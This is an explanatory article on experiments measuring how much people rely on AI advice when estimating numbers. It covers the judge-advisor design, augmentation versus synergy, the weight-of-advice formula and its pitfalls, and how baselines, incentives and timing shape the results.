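# Human reliance on AI advice in estimation tasks

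## What happens in an experiment on AI advice?

Human reliance on AI advice is how much people let a computer system's answer change their own. Psychologists, computer scientists and management researchers study it in experiments, and in many of these the answer is a number, such as a price, a count or next month's sales. The participant estimates the number, sees an AI's estimate of it, and then estimates again. The AI may be a statistical model fitted to past cases or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The procedure is much the same for both, because in either case the participant sees an estimate, sometimes with a few words of explanation.

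In a hypothetical trial, a participant sees a photograph of a jar that holds 450 beans and writes down an initial estimate of 300. The screen then shows the AI's estimate, 500. The participant, who still does not know the true count, gives a final estimate of 380.

The participant's initial estimate misses by 150 beans, the AI's by 50 and the participant's final estimate by 70. The advice more than halves the participant's error, but the AI alone is still more accurate. The jar trial therefore shows augmentation, which means that the human with AI advice does better than the human alone, but not synergy, which means that the human with AI advice does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) write the two as inequalities. If H, AI and HAI stand for the performance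 of the human, the AI and the combination, augmentation is HAI > H and synergy is HAI > max(H, AI). Many papers call synergy "complementarity".

Augmentation and synergy describe averages over many trials and people, because a poor estimator can be lucky on a single jar. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants each made numerical forecasts in four practice rounds and 32 main rounds, giving 2,208 main-round observations. Their final forecasts were more accurate on average than their initial ones in every block of the experiment. This is evidence of augmentation, but testing for synergy would also require scoring the AI by itself.

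Which comparison matters depends on how the AI will be used. Vaccaro and colleagues allow that augmentation is a sensible standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Elsewhere, they argue, most people who talk about the promise of human-AI teams are assuming synergy, since otherwise one would use the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. Experimenters often lack the data to check for synergy. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up on generative AI that used AI agents to search and code the literature, collected 1,955 effect sizes from many kinds of tasks, but only 171 came with a score for the AI alone. On average, both meta-analyses found that the combination did better than the human alone but worse than the better of the human and the AI.

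### A procedure from research on human advisers

The three steps of the bean trial come from psychology experiments on advice between people. In this judge-advisor design, one party gives advice and only the participant, called the "judge", gives the final answer. Sniezek and Buckley introduced the design in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995) to fill a gap in earlier research. According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), research on groups had mostly looked at equals who reach a judgement together, and research on individual judgement had looked at people by themselves. Neither covered a patient with a doctor's recommendation or a manager with a report from staff. The judge usually forms an opinion before the advice arrives, so that the experimenter can see how far the advice moves it.

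Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed this work in *Advice taking and decision-making*, and Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues covered another 143 studies, published between 2006 and 2020, in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. People repeatedly give advice less weight than it deserves. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the initial estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers. It is about 30% for a typical participant, according to Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, although 50% would be the sensible default for two independent estimates of similar quality. In the jar trial it is 80 beans out of 200, or 40%, so the made-up participant gives advice a little more weight than a typical participant does.

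Researchers could easily replace the human adviser with a computer, partly because the human adviser was often absent already. In many of the studies that Treffenstädt discusses, the "adviser" was a series of computer-generated numbers, or estimates from people in an earlier experiment. He considers this a weakness because an absent adviser cannot react when the judge ignores the advice, and his own experiments examine those reactions. As early as 1995, the year of Sniezek and Buckley's paper, Lim and O'Connor had people combine their own judgement with statistical forecasts. Participants gave the forecasts too little weight, even though the forecasts were better and participants learned the actual outcomes. Bailey and colleagues count an algorithm as an adviser like any other.

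This design is now standard in studies of AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measure whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used a sequential procedure of this sort. Findings about human advisers may not all apply to AI. Harvey and Fischer, two psychologists whom Treffenstädt cites, suspected that people take a token amount of advice to avoid offending the adviser, who might then stop helping. That motive seems unlikely to apply when the adviser is a regression model.

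Language models do more than supply a number. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that the models' answers can be partly correct, are written in fluent and often confident prose, and tend to agree with what the user already believes. A trial that only shows a number such as "500" on a screen has none of these features, so it can isolate how people use numerical advice but does not closely resemble a conversation with a chatbot.

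### What people estimate

Typical questions include the number of coins in a jar and the distance between two cities, according to Bailey and colleagues. The experiments they pooled also asked participants to estimate rental prices, the cost of holidays and furniture, and coffee sales. Prices and counts of objects in pictures suit these experiments because most people have some idea of the answer but few know it exactly. Forecasts of sales or demand are closer to what companies want from AI advisers.

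Some of these questions have no single correct answer at the time of the trial. If a participant predicts how patients will rate a physician, the experimenter can always measure how far the advice moved the prediction, but can only score the prediction's accuracy against whatever standard the study adopts. Probability estimates are also hard to score individually. If an AI estimates a 70% chance of rain, even a sound estimate will be off by 30 points if it rains and 70 if it doesn't, so distinguishing a good forecaster from a bad one requires averaging over many days.

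### What estimation adds to yes-or-no tasks

Much of what researchers know about people and AI comes from experiments in which participants choose from a fixed set of options instead of estimating a number. These experiments produced about 85% of the effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. They can follow the same steps as estimation experiments. In the yes-or-no experiment of *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with a confidence rating, saw an AI's prediction and its explanation, and then predicted again. But choices give researchers different information than estimates do, as the bean jar example shows.

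An experiment might ask whether the jar holds more than 400 beans. A participant who estimates 300 answers no. The AI estimates 500 and answers yes, which is correct. After seeing the AI's answer, the participant raises their estimate to 380 and still answers no. The advice removed more than half of the error in the participant's estimate, but the recorded answers make it look as if the participant ignored it. If the AI had estimated 350, it would also have answered no, and the trial would have revealed nothing about reliance because there would have been no disagreement.

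An experimenter learns more per trial from estimates than from choices. According to Treffenstädt, this is why researchers on advice often prefer numbers. With choices, the usual measure is the proportion of final decisions that match the advice, which stays coarse unless participants work through many items. With numbers, people can move part of the way toward the advice, and they do. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, revisit four experiments by Soll and Larrick. Judges in those experiments kept their own estimate or adopted the advice outright in close to half of the cases, averaged the two in about a fifth, and seem to have used some other mixture in the remaining cases, which made up more than 30%.

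The size and direction of an estimate's error also affect what the advice does. Suppose the participant again starts from 300, which is 150 beans too low, and always moves 40% of the way to the AI's estimate.

| AI's estimate | AI's error | Final estimate | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 380 | 70 |
| 350 | 100 | 320 | 130 |
| 630 | 180 | 432 | 18 |
| 180 | 270 | 252 | 198 |

When the AI estimates 350, its advice is poor but less wrong than the participant's own estimate, so it still helps. When the AI estimates 630, it is further from the truth than the participant, yet the final estimate is the best in the table, because the participant guessed too low and the AI too high, and the two errors largely cancel. When the AI estimates 180, both are too low, the AI more so, and any movement towards its advice makes the final estimate worse.

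The result in the third row also holds for other numbers. Bednarik and Schultze analyze the case in which judge and adviser err independently and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Over many trials, averaging the two estimates then improves on the judge's own as long as the adviser's error variance (the average of the squared errors) is less than three times the judge's. This means averaging helps until the adviser's typical error is about 1.7 times as large as the judge's. The same is not true of yes-or-no questions, because no answer lies halfway between yes and no. The result also depends on the errors being independent, which they are not if the same feature of the picture misleads both the person and the AI.

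### Relying too much and too little

Good use of advice is easy to define when answers are either right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis say that people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice, and that appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. Researchers can then classify each disagreement between participant and AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "correct self-reliance" for a participant who keeps a right answer despite wrong advice, and "incorrect self-reliance" for one who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice, as the bean counter did in the yes-or-no version.

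All of these terms describe behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues stress this for overreliance, which people often confuse with trust. Someone may distrust a system but follow it to save time, or think highly of it but still prefer their own estimate. Ibrahim and colleagues also trace overreliance and underreliance back to Parasuraman and Riley, who described the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in 1997.

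The definitions need rewording for numerical estimates, which are almost never exactly right. Overreliance is following advice when one's own estimate was better. Underreliance is ignoring or discounting advice that was better than one's own estimate. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it improves the answer and keeping one's own estimate when it does not. The participant who went from 300 to 380 under-relied, because the AI's estimate of 500 was closer to the true value of 450. Any final estimate between 400 and 500 would have been closer still.

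The definitions conflict when the advice is 630. The participant's own estimate was better than the advice, so copying the AI would have been overreliance and would have raised the error from 150 to 180. But moving 40% of the way toward the advice cut the error to 18, and any final estimate between 300 and 600 would have been an improvement. Assessing reliance in an estimation task therefore requires measuring how far someone moved toward the advice and how that changed the error, not just whether they followed it.

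The experimenter knows that the jar holds 450 beans but the participant does not, so judging one trial in hindsight can be unfair to a participant who acted reasonably. A participant had good reason to stop at 380 if they had seen the same AI miss earlier jars by 200 beans, but not if they had seen it come within 20 every time.

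## How are the human-alone, AI-alone and combined conditions set up?

The scores for people alone, the AI alone and people with advice all depend on the experimenter's choices. For example, people may try less hard on their own estimates if they know that advice is coming, and the AI may look strong or weak depending on which items the experimenter picks.

### One apartment task in four versions

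*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues; preprint 2018, published 2021) reports four experiments that used nearly the same task but different procedures, which makes the effects of the procedure easier to see. The adviser was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. The findings may therefore not carry over to a chatbot that can give arguments for its estimate.

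The researchers recruited 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and asked them what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Some worked with a model that used all eight facts, others with a model that used only floor area and bathrooms. In each group, some could see the model's arithmetic (a "clear" model), for instance that each bathroom added $350,000, while others saw only its prediction (a "black box"). The researchers chose the ordinary apartments so that both models' predictions rounded to the same price. On these apartments, all four groups therefore received the same advice and differed only in what they knew about how the model produced it.

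In the original version, 1,250 people took part, 252 of them without a model. Everyone practised on ten apartments, learning each one's sale price afterwards, and then moved on to twelve new apartments whose prices they did not learn. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price.

On the ten ordinary apartments, people with a model were on average more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model itself, a result called augmentation without synergy. The researchers had expected people to follow a clear two-feature model more closely than a black box with eight features. People found it easier to guess what the clear model would predict, but their own price estimates followed the two models about equally closely.

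The last two apartments each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. Both models overpriced them, because each bathroom added $350,000 however few bedrooms there were. The ranking reversed on the two-bathroom apartment, where people without a model were the most accurate, people with a model came next and the model itself was the worst. The researchers had made up the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no sale price, but they could still measure how far people moved away from the inflated prediction. People who saw a clear model moved away less than people who saw a black box, although one might expect seeing a model's arithmetic to help people catch its mistakes.

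Participants may have been unfamiliar with New York prices, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American ones. The results were much the same. In both versions, people who saw the clear model with all eight features made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

The remaining two versions changed the steps that participants went through.

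| Version | Participants | Human-alone baseline | Steps before the final estimate | Clear models and the three-bathroom apartments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | Separate group without a model | Guess the model's prediction, then see it | People corrected clear models less |
| Prices divided by ten | 750 | Separate group without a model | Guess the model's prediction, then see it | People corrected clear models less |
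| Initial estimate first | 1,000 | Participants' own initial estimates | Estimate the price, later see the prediction | No detectable difference |
| Warning notice | 800 | None | See the prediction | People corrected clear models less, unless they saw a warning |

The disadvantage of the clear models disappeared when participants gave initial estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for why it had appeared in the earlier versions. Participants who could see the model's arithmetic may have had too much to look at and missed the odd mix of rooms. Those with the clear two-feature model were also good at guessing its prediction. So when the model overpriced an apartment, they had just written down a number that was too high, which may have pulled up their own estimate.

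The version with the warning notice partly separates these explanations. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, yet people with a clear model again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so the guessing step cannot be the whole cause. Half of the participants saw a red notice saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, the clear model did no detectable harm, which fits the idea that people had overlooked the room counts.

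Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that making an initial estimate helps people catch an AI's mistakes by making them look at the apartment before the model, but they say this still needs testing. The researchers did not randomly assign people to make or skip an initial estimate in any of the four versions, and the version with initial estimates also had three practice apartments instead of ten and no questions about confidence.

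### A separate group or the same person's initial estimate

A separate group without advice gives a human-alone score that nothing about the AI can influence. But people differ a great deal in how well they estimate, so the experimenter needs large groups to average out the differences. Comparing each person's initial and final estimates removes much of that variation and lets the experimenter calculate the weight of advice, but it assumes that the initial estimate is what the person would have said if there had been no AI.

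That assumption can fail because people put less effort into an estimate they expect to revise. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues had almost 1,500 people estimate the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna (*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, 2024 working paper, published in *Management Science* in 2026). About a third got no advice. Participants who expected an algorithm's estimate spent around six seconds less on each of their own initial estimates than participants who did not.

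People also learn from advice, so it affects their later initial estimates. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) tested this with human advisers in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*. In one experiment, 189 students estimated the distances between European capitals in ten practice trials without advice, then in twenty more trials. One group continued without advice. The others received the estimates of earlier participants, either from one adviser throughout or from a different adviser each time.

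Schultze and colleagues measured error as the average miss in percent of the true distance. In the later trials, students with an adviser had an error of 47.5% on their initial estimates and 42.6% on their final ones, while the group without advice ended at 70.6%. The measured benefit of advice is therefore about 5 percentage points when researchers compare initial and final estimates, but 28 when they compare students with and without advisers. Schultze and colleagues conclude that learning accounted for about 83% of the benefit and that combining the student's estimate with the adviser's on each trial accounted for the rest.

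The 83% is imprecise because errors in the group without advice had a standard deviation larger than their mean. But comparing students with their own earlier performance supports a similar conclusion. Those who later had an adviser were off by roughly 63% during practice. Measured against that error, about three quarters of their improvement was already present in their initial estimates, before they combined those estimates with advice on a given trial.

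In a second experiment, 132 students estimated the weights of objects such as a hammer or an umbrella. The adviser was the best, the median or the worst of 61 earlier participants, and the students knew which. After the first trial, the students' initial estimates had an average error of 84% with the best adviser, 120% with the median one and 235% with the worst, compared with 199% for students without an adviser. Good advice therefore improved these baseline estimates considerably, but the difference between having the worst adviser and having none was not statistically significant.

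The same thing can happen with an AI. In a pilot for the apartment study, participants worked on one apartment at a time, estimating its price, seeing the model's prediction and then revising their estimate. Those with the clear two-feature model soon gave initial estimates that were closer to its predictions than other participants' were, even before seeing the prediction for that apartment. The researchers suspected that these participants had learned how much the model added for each bathroom and square foot and were doing the sum themselves. In the full experiment, the researchers therefore collected all twelve initial estimates before mentioning any model.

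The right baseline depends on the question. A company that wants to know how its staff would do without any AI needs a baseline from people who have never had the advice. If it wants to know how much staff who already work with the AI gain by revising their estimates after seeing the advice, it can use their initial estimates. Learning from the advice mostly affects the test for augmentation. The test for synergy doesn't use the human-alone score when the AI is more accurate than people, so a somewhat better baseline rarely changes the result. But learning can also make people's errors more like the AI's, which reduces the benefit of combining the two estimates.

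### Advice with the question or after a first answer

Many tools show their estimate immediately, so the user never makes one unaided. Experimenters can copy this by showing the advice together with the question, which researchers call concurrent advice. The bean trial used a sequential procedure instead.

Concurrent advice gives the experimenter less information than collecting an initial estimate before showing the advice. A participant whose final estimate is close to the AI's may have made a large revision or may have agreed with the AI from the start. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that the distance between the final estimate and the AI's prediction is the same in both cases. The experimenter needs an initial estimate to distinguish them.

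Sequential advice may affect people's final estimates, because they may defend an initial number once they have written it down. With concurrent advice, they may instead start from the AI's number and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If so, reliance would be lower in a sequential experiment than with an ordinary tool.

There is little direct evidence for estimation tasks. Introzzi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (2024/2025), compared the two procedures in a study where people estimated prices with advice from Google's Gemini. Estimates improved by similar amounts under both procedures, and people relied on the AI to a similar degree. On average, the assisted estimates were better than unaided ones but no better than those of the best evaluator available. This is a single study with one kind of item, so the procedures could differ elsewhere, but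 it gives no reason to think that sequential experiments badly mismeasure how much people rely on AI.

Researchers have varied the timing in more detail in a yes-or-no task. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with an AI that was right about 92.5% of the pairs. They compared concurrent advice with three alternatives:

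- The AI's answer appeared only if the participant pressed a key to see it. Participants followed the answers they had asked for more often than answers that appeared automatically.
- The participant could press a key to see a similarity rating. Participants followed the AI less in this condition than when the rating appeared automatically, and overreliance fell.
- The AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted the participant's own decision. Participants followed it less, and they rejected wrong advice with more confidence.

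None of the alternatives changed overall accuracy significantly. Holding back the advice could reduce overreliance, but it also made people ignore more of the correct advice, which is a bad tradeoff when the AI is right about twelve times as often as it is wrong. People probably ask for advice on pairs they find difficult, so the higher rate of agreement in the first condition may also be due more to the pairs than to the procedure.

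### Real advice and constructed advice

In the apartment and Airbnb studies, the advice came from a model that the researchers had trained on real listings or sales. Someone could use that model, so it makes sense to compare its error with that of the assisted participants. In other studies, researchers make up the advice. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 business students played the part of hosts who rent out a property online. They learned that similar units had rented successfully at $110 to $170, chose a price, and then saw a recommendation from a human or an AI adviser. Such a study can measure how far people move towards the advice, but it cannot show synergy in any useful sense because its "AI alone" condition is not a real system.

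Researchers still have good reason to construct advice, because an accurate model makes few large mistakes and an experiment with a dozen items might contain none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had a real model but still had to invent their three-bathroom apartment, because no apartment in their data led both models to the same bad prediction.

A compromise is to take a real model and change some of its answers. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) criticizes an example by Rastogi and colleagues (2022). Their participants used a model that they believed to be 85% accurate to help predict whether students would pass or fail a class, which is a yes-or-no task. The researchers reversed eight of the model's predictions in the 36 test trials. In a further experiment, they weakened the model instead. On the items that the AI got wrong, people without AI were more accurate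 than people with it, which the researchers took as evidence of anchoring bias.

Collins disagrees, arguing that the only way to avoid any loss when the AI is wrong is to ignore it, and that people with good grounds to think an AI is right 85% of the time should not do that. The charts also showed the reverse pattern, with people doing much better with AI on the items it got right. His objection applies to any experiment with planted errors. Such an experiment can show how well people catch mistakes, but the overall effect of the advice depends on how many mistakes the experimenter includes. In the apartment study, two of the twelve test apartments were unusual, and if six had been, the model's advice might have looked bad.

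### The items and information behind the AI's score

Even a real AI's accuracy depends on the cases used to measure it. The model of Rastogi and colleagues was right on 85% of the training examples that the researchers picked to show participants, 70.8% of the full training set and 66.5% of the test set. After the eight reversals, the advice in the test trials was right 58% of the time. Participants expected 85%, but a fair test of synergy compares their accuracy with 58%, the accuracy of the advice they received.

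Comparisons of estimates can also mislead if the AI's error is measured on different items from the ones people judged. Suppose an AI misses by 50 beans on average over a thousand jars but by 80 on the thirty jars in an experiment, and that people with its advice miss by 65 on those thirty. They did better than the AI, but a researcher who uses the figure of 50 will conclude that they did worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing participants with the model's error on the same ten apartments, although they also reported that their models explained 82% of the variation in prices across the whole data set.

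With open data, other researchers can make this comparison later. Collins did so for an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), in which people could choose to use a model's forecasts and, in some conditions, to adjust them. He compared the errors of only those participants who chose the model with the errors its unadjusted forecasts would have produced. Participants who could adjust each forecast by a limited amount did about as well as the model, while those who could change ten of the forecasts did worse. The comparison leaves out people who turned the model down, who may have been better or worse forecasters.

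The experimenter also decides what information the person and the model each get. In the apartment study, everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so people with the two-feature model had six facts that it did not use. The extra facts gave people little to add on the ordinary apartments, because the model with all eight features was hardly more accurate than the two-feature one.

In the Vienna experiment, participants saw a photo, a description and a map of each apartment, while the algorithm used only eight details of the listing, such as the district and the number of beds. When the researchers fitted a formula that predicted the true price from both estimates, the coefficient was about 0.85 for the algorithm's estimate and only about 0.05 for the participant's initial estimate. Either the photo contained little useful information that the algorithm lacked, or participants could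 not use it to estimate the price more accurately.

Some experimenters deliberately give participants information that the AI lacks. In a further experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained the model without three facts that participants could see: how much a student studied, how much they socialized and whether they received extra educational support. By Collins's account, people with this model did about as well as the model alone, so there was no synergy even with the extra information. Synergy would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a school that has these facts on file can give them to the model, and the better comparison is then with the model that has them. Withholding information imitates practice fairly only where the AI really cannot have it, for instance because a client mentions it in conversation.

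### Feedback after each item

Some experimenters reveal the true answer after each item, and others never do. Participants learn about both the task and the AI from this feedback, and the two effects are hard to separate. If they use the advice better towards the end, they may have become better at estimating, learned how good the AI is, or both. Without feedback, participants who give good advice little weight may not know that it is good.

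The apartment study gave participants feedback during practice but not during the test. People without a model also saw the sale prices during practice, so all groups had the same chance to learn about the market. In the versions with New York prices and scaled-down prices, the unusual apartments always came last, because earlier research had found that people trust a model less after they see it make a mistake. If those apartments had appeared in the middle, the researchers could not have told whether people were reacting to the current apartment or to an earlier one that the model had clearly overpriced.

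### Paying people for accuracy

Participants in the apartment study received a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, and those in the experiments of Schultze and colleagues received €4 or €5, however well they estimated. With a flat fee, participants lose no money by copying the AI without thinking or by ignoring it. Paying for accuracy should make people more careful, but it may not make them use the advice more. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an early abstract of the Vienna study by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, cites experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives seemed to encourage people to work harder on their own answers instead of relying on the algorithm.

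The Vienna experiment paid some participants a fixed amount, paid others according to their own accuracy, and had the rest compete in a tournament. Within each pay group, some participants got no advice, some got an estimate from an AI, and some got an estimate from an AI that the researchers described as also including the judgement of human experts.

Greiner and colleagues report that people spent more time on the task and relied more on the algorithm when they were paid for individual accuracy or competed in a tournament than when they received fixed pay. The effect was moderate. Among participants with plain AI advice, pay for individual accuracy raised the weight of advice by about 9 percentage points over the last five apartments, and the tournament raised it by about 7. Describing the AI as including human expertise also increased reliance, mostly among people on fixed pay.

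It is less clear whether the incentives improved the estimates. According to the early abstract, performance increased both with and without advice, but the abstract of the 2024 working paper mentions only effort and reliance. In the full results, people with advice made much smaller errors than people without it, and those who gave it more weight did better, but the pay schemes did not significantly reduce the final error among people with advice. The final error depends on a person's initial estimate and how far they move from it, and participants varied widely in both. When the researchers recalculated the final estimates as if everyone had given the advice their group's average weight, pay for individual accuracy did reduce the error, but the tournament still made no significant difference.

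Introzzi also found in his thesis that larger economic incentives tended to make people slower without noticeably improving their final judgements. Making the adviser more competent improved people's use of advice more than raising the incentives did. Flat fees therefore probably don't explain why assisted participants so often do worse than the AI, although flat fees may lower the measured weight of advice by several percentage points.

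## How is reliance on advice measured?

In estimation experiments, researchers usually measure reliance with the weight of advice, which they calculate with this formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For the jar trial, this gives (380 − 300) / (500 − 300), or 0.4. A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they copied it. Researchers often describe the final estimate as a weighted average of the advice and the participant's own first estimate, because giving the advice a weight of 0.4 and the first estimate the remaining 0.6 produces the final estimate: 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 300 = 380.

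The weight is a ratio with no units, so researchers can average it across estimates of beans, dollars and kilometres. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, it is the only common measure of reliance that carries over from choices to numerical estimates. But the formula does not include the true answer, so the weight does not measure whether the advice improved the estimate. The participant's weight is 0.4 whether the jar holds 450 beans or 250, although moving toward the advice would have raised their error from 50 to 130 if it held 250.

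### Where the formula breaks down

If the AI's estimate equals the participant's initial estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. The advice may still have affected the participant, for example by making them more confident, but the formula only measures changes in the estimate.

A small difference between a participant's first estimate and the advice can also distort the average weight. Suppose a participant estimates 300, the AI suggests 302, and the participant looks at the jar again and settles on 310. The weight is 10 / 2 = 5. If nine other participants each have a weight of 0.4, the average of all ten is 0.86, which looks as if people nearly copied the AI.

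Researchers often drop trials in which the advice is close to the person's initial estimate. They also set weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0. Dropping close trials can change the average weight, because people treat close advice differently from distant advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes a study by Minson and colleagues in which people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate. The paper's own experiment, on distances between European capitals, found a curved relationship instead. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) reports that people in that experiment discounted advice that was either very close to their estimate or very far from it. An average weight therefore depends partly on how far the advice is from the initial estimates in an experiment.

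Cutting off weights below 0 or above 1 can hide sensible answers. Two participants might each estimate 300 beans, then see the AI's estimate of 500. One has noticed that the AI usually counts too few beans and answers 520, for a weight of 1.1. The other is surprised by the AI's estimate, counts one layer of beans carefully and answers 280. Their weight of −0.1 becomes 0, the same as for a participant who never looked at the advice.

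When people estimate probabilities, the best response to advice can have a weight far above 1. Suppose rain and no rain were equally likely at first, a person's evidence suggests a 70% chance of rain, and an AI with independent evidence estimates 75%. Together, the evidence supports rain more strongly than either piece does alone. The odds of 7 to 3 and 3 to 1 multiply to 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%. Someone who moves from 70% to 87.5% has a weight of 17.5 / 5 = 3.5, but a researcher who caps weights at 1 would record that this person adopted the AI's estimate.

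How much these rules matter depends on the data. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports average weights for three advisers at four minimum gaps, each with and without the cut-offs at 0 and 1. No adviser's average changed by more than 0.03. The forecasts could run into the hundreds and few were close to the advice, so the rules removed little.

Chatbots pose a different problem because they may not give a single number. If a chatbot answers that the jar holds "400 to 600 beans, depending on their size", the researcher has to choose which value to use in the denominator. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that conversation makes it harder to separate the user's contribution from the AI's, since earlier replies can shape how the user frames the question. An initial estimate that someone forms halfway through a chat is therefore not independent of the AI.

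### One average for different behaviour

Suppose participants are estimating the number of beans in a jar that holds 450. They all start at 300 and then see AI advice of 500. If everyone moves halfway to the advice, they all answer 400 and miss by 50. If half of them copy the advice and the other half ignore it, half miss by 50 and half by 150, for an average of 100. The mean weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, but the mean error is twice as large in the second.

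Choosing one of the two estimates can also work better than averaging them. For example, a participant might again start at 300 and the AI might again estimate 500 for each of two jars, but one jar holds 450 beans and the other 310. Copying the AI on the first jar and keeping the initial estimate on the second gives errors of 50 and 10, while going halfway on both gives errors of 50 and 90. The mean weight is again 0.5 in both cases. Choosing works better only if people can tell which estimate is better, and Bednarik and Schultze note that averaging gave better estimates than choosing in most of the situations that earlier researchers analyzed.

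Himmelstein and Budescu show that this mixture of strategies is common. In each of the three studies they reanalyzed, the weights clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Their "dual hurdle" model therefore describes advice taking in two steps. A participant first declines the advice (a weight of exactly 0), adopts it (a weight of exactly 1) or compromises. Those who compromise then choose a weight between 0 and 1. The model estimates the probability of each choice in the first step and the average and spread of the weights in the second. Each of these can depend on factors such as the distance between the two estimates.

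The average weight then equals the share of people who adopt the advice plus the product of the share who compromise and their average weight. If 40% decline, 10% adopt and 50% compromise with an average weight of 0.5, the overall average is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. A group of people who all moved cautiously toward the advice could have the same average, but here those who compromised went halfway on average, and the figure is low because so many people ignored the advice.

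Himmelstein and Budescu argue that the zeros recorded when people ignore advice greatly lower the average weight given to advice, which leads researchers to conclude that people weigh advice too lightly. Their results from the European capitals experiment are more mixed. People gave little weight to advice very close to their own estimates because they often declined it outright, but the general underweighting of advice came mainly from people who compromised and moved too little. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed a study that compared algorithmic with human advisers, the difference was in whether people used the advice at all.

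The model does not allow weights above 1. Someone who sees advice of 497 and answers 500 has effectively adopted it, but their weight is slightly above 1. If the researcher lowers such weights to 1, this person correctly counts as an adopter, but so does the participant who deliberately answered 520. Himmelstein and Budescu also describe the model's first step as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort one, but the estimates alone cannot confirm this because they do not show how hard anyone thought.

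### Regression weights and a forecasting experiment

Another remedy is to fit one equation to all the trials instead of calculating a ratio for each. The researcher looks for the weight w that makes

final estimate = w × advice + (1 − w) × initial estimate

as accurate as possible across the data, by minimizing the squared differences between the two sides. A trial in which the two estimates are equal no longer causes an error, because it simply carries no information about w. Trials in which they are close count for very little. The participant who went from 300 to 310 after seeing 302, with a ratio of 5, would hardly affect the result.

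An equation with a single w gives every person and every item the same weight on advice. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, use a "mixed-effects" model, in which the weight on a particular trial is an overall average plus adjustments for the person, the item and any experimental conditions. The adjustments are needed because experimenters usually collect many answers from each person and about each item. If one participant trusts all advice, their thirty answers are not thirty independent pieces of evidence that people in general do. Rebholz and colleagues say that the ratio formulas are simple but pose several measurement problems and tie research to one experimental procedure. The regression still produces an average, so it does not by itself distinguish people who choose either their own estimate or the advice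 from people who compromise between the two.

The choice of method can change the conclusions, as the experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* illustrates. Participants played city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme. The initial forecast counted for 25% of each round's score and the final one for 75%.

The researchers labeled each recommendation as coming from "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. They had fixed all the numbers in advance, so no live AI or expert took part. Each participant saw each adviser alone in two rounds, and the researchers calculated the weights in two ways.

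| Adviser | Weight from pooled regression (95% interval) | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42–0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36–0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37–0.71) | 0.44 |

Both columns use the same data. According to the regression, participants gave the enterprise AI the most weight of the three, and more than they gave their own forecasts. According to the average weight of advice, they gave it the least weight and stayed closer to their own forecasts.

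The results differ because the average counts all rounds equally, while the pooled regression counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap between the advice and the initial forecast. A round with a gap of 200 therefore counts 400 times as much as one with a gap of 10. The regression's higher weights on advice suggest that participants moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their own forecast, perhaps because a large gap often meant that they had little idea of the answer. Minson and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

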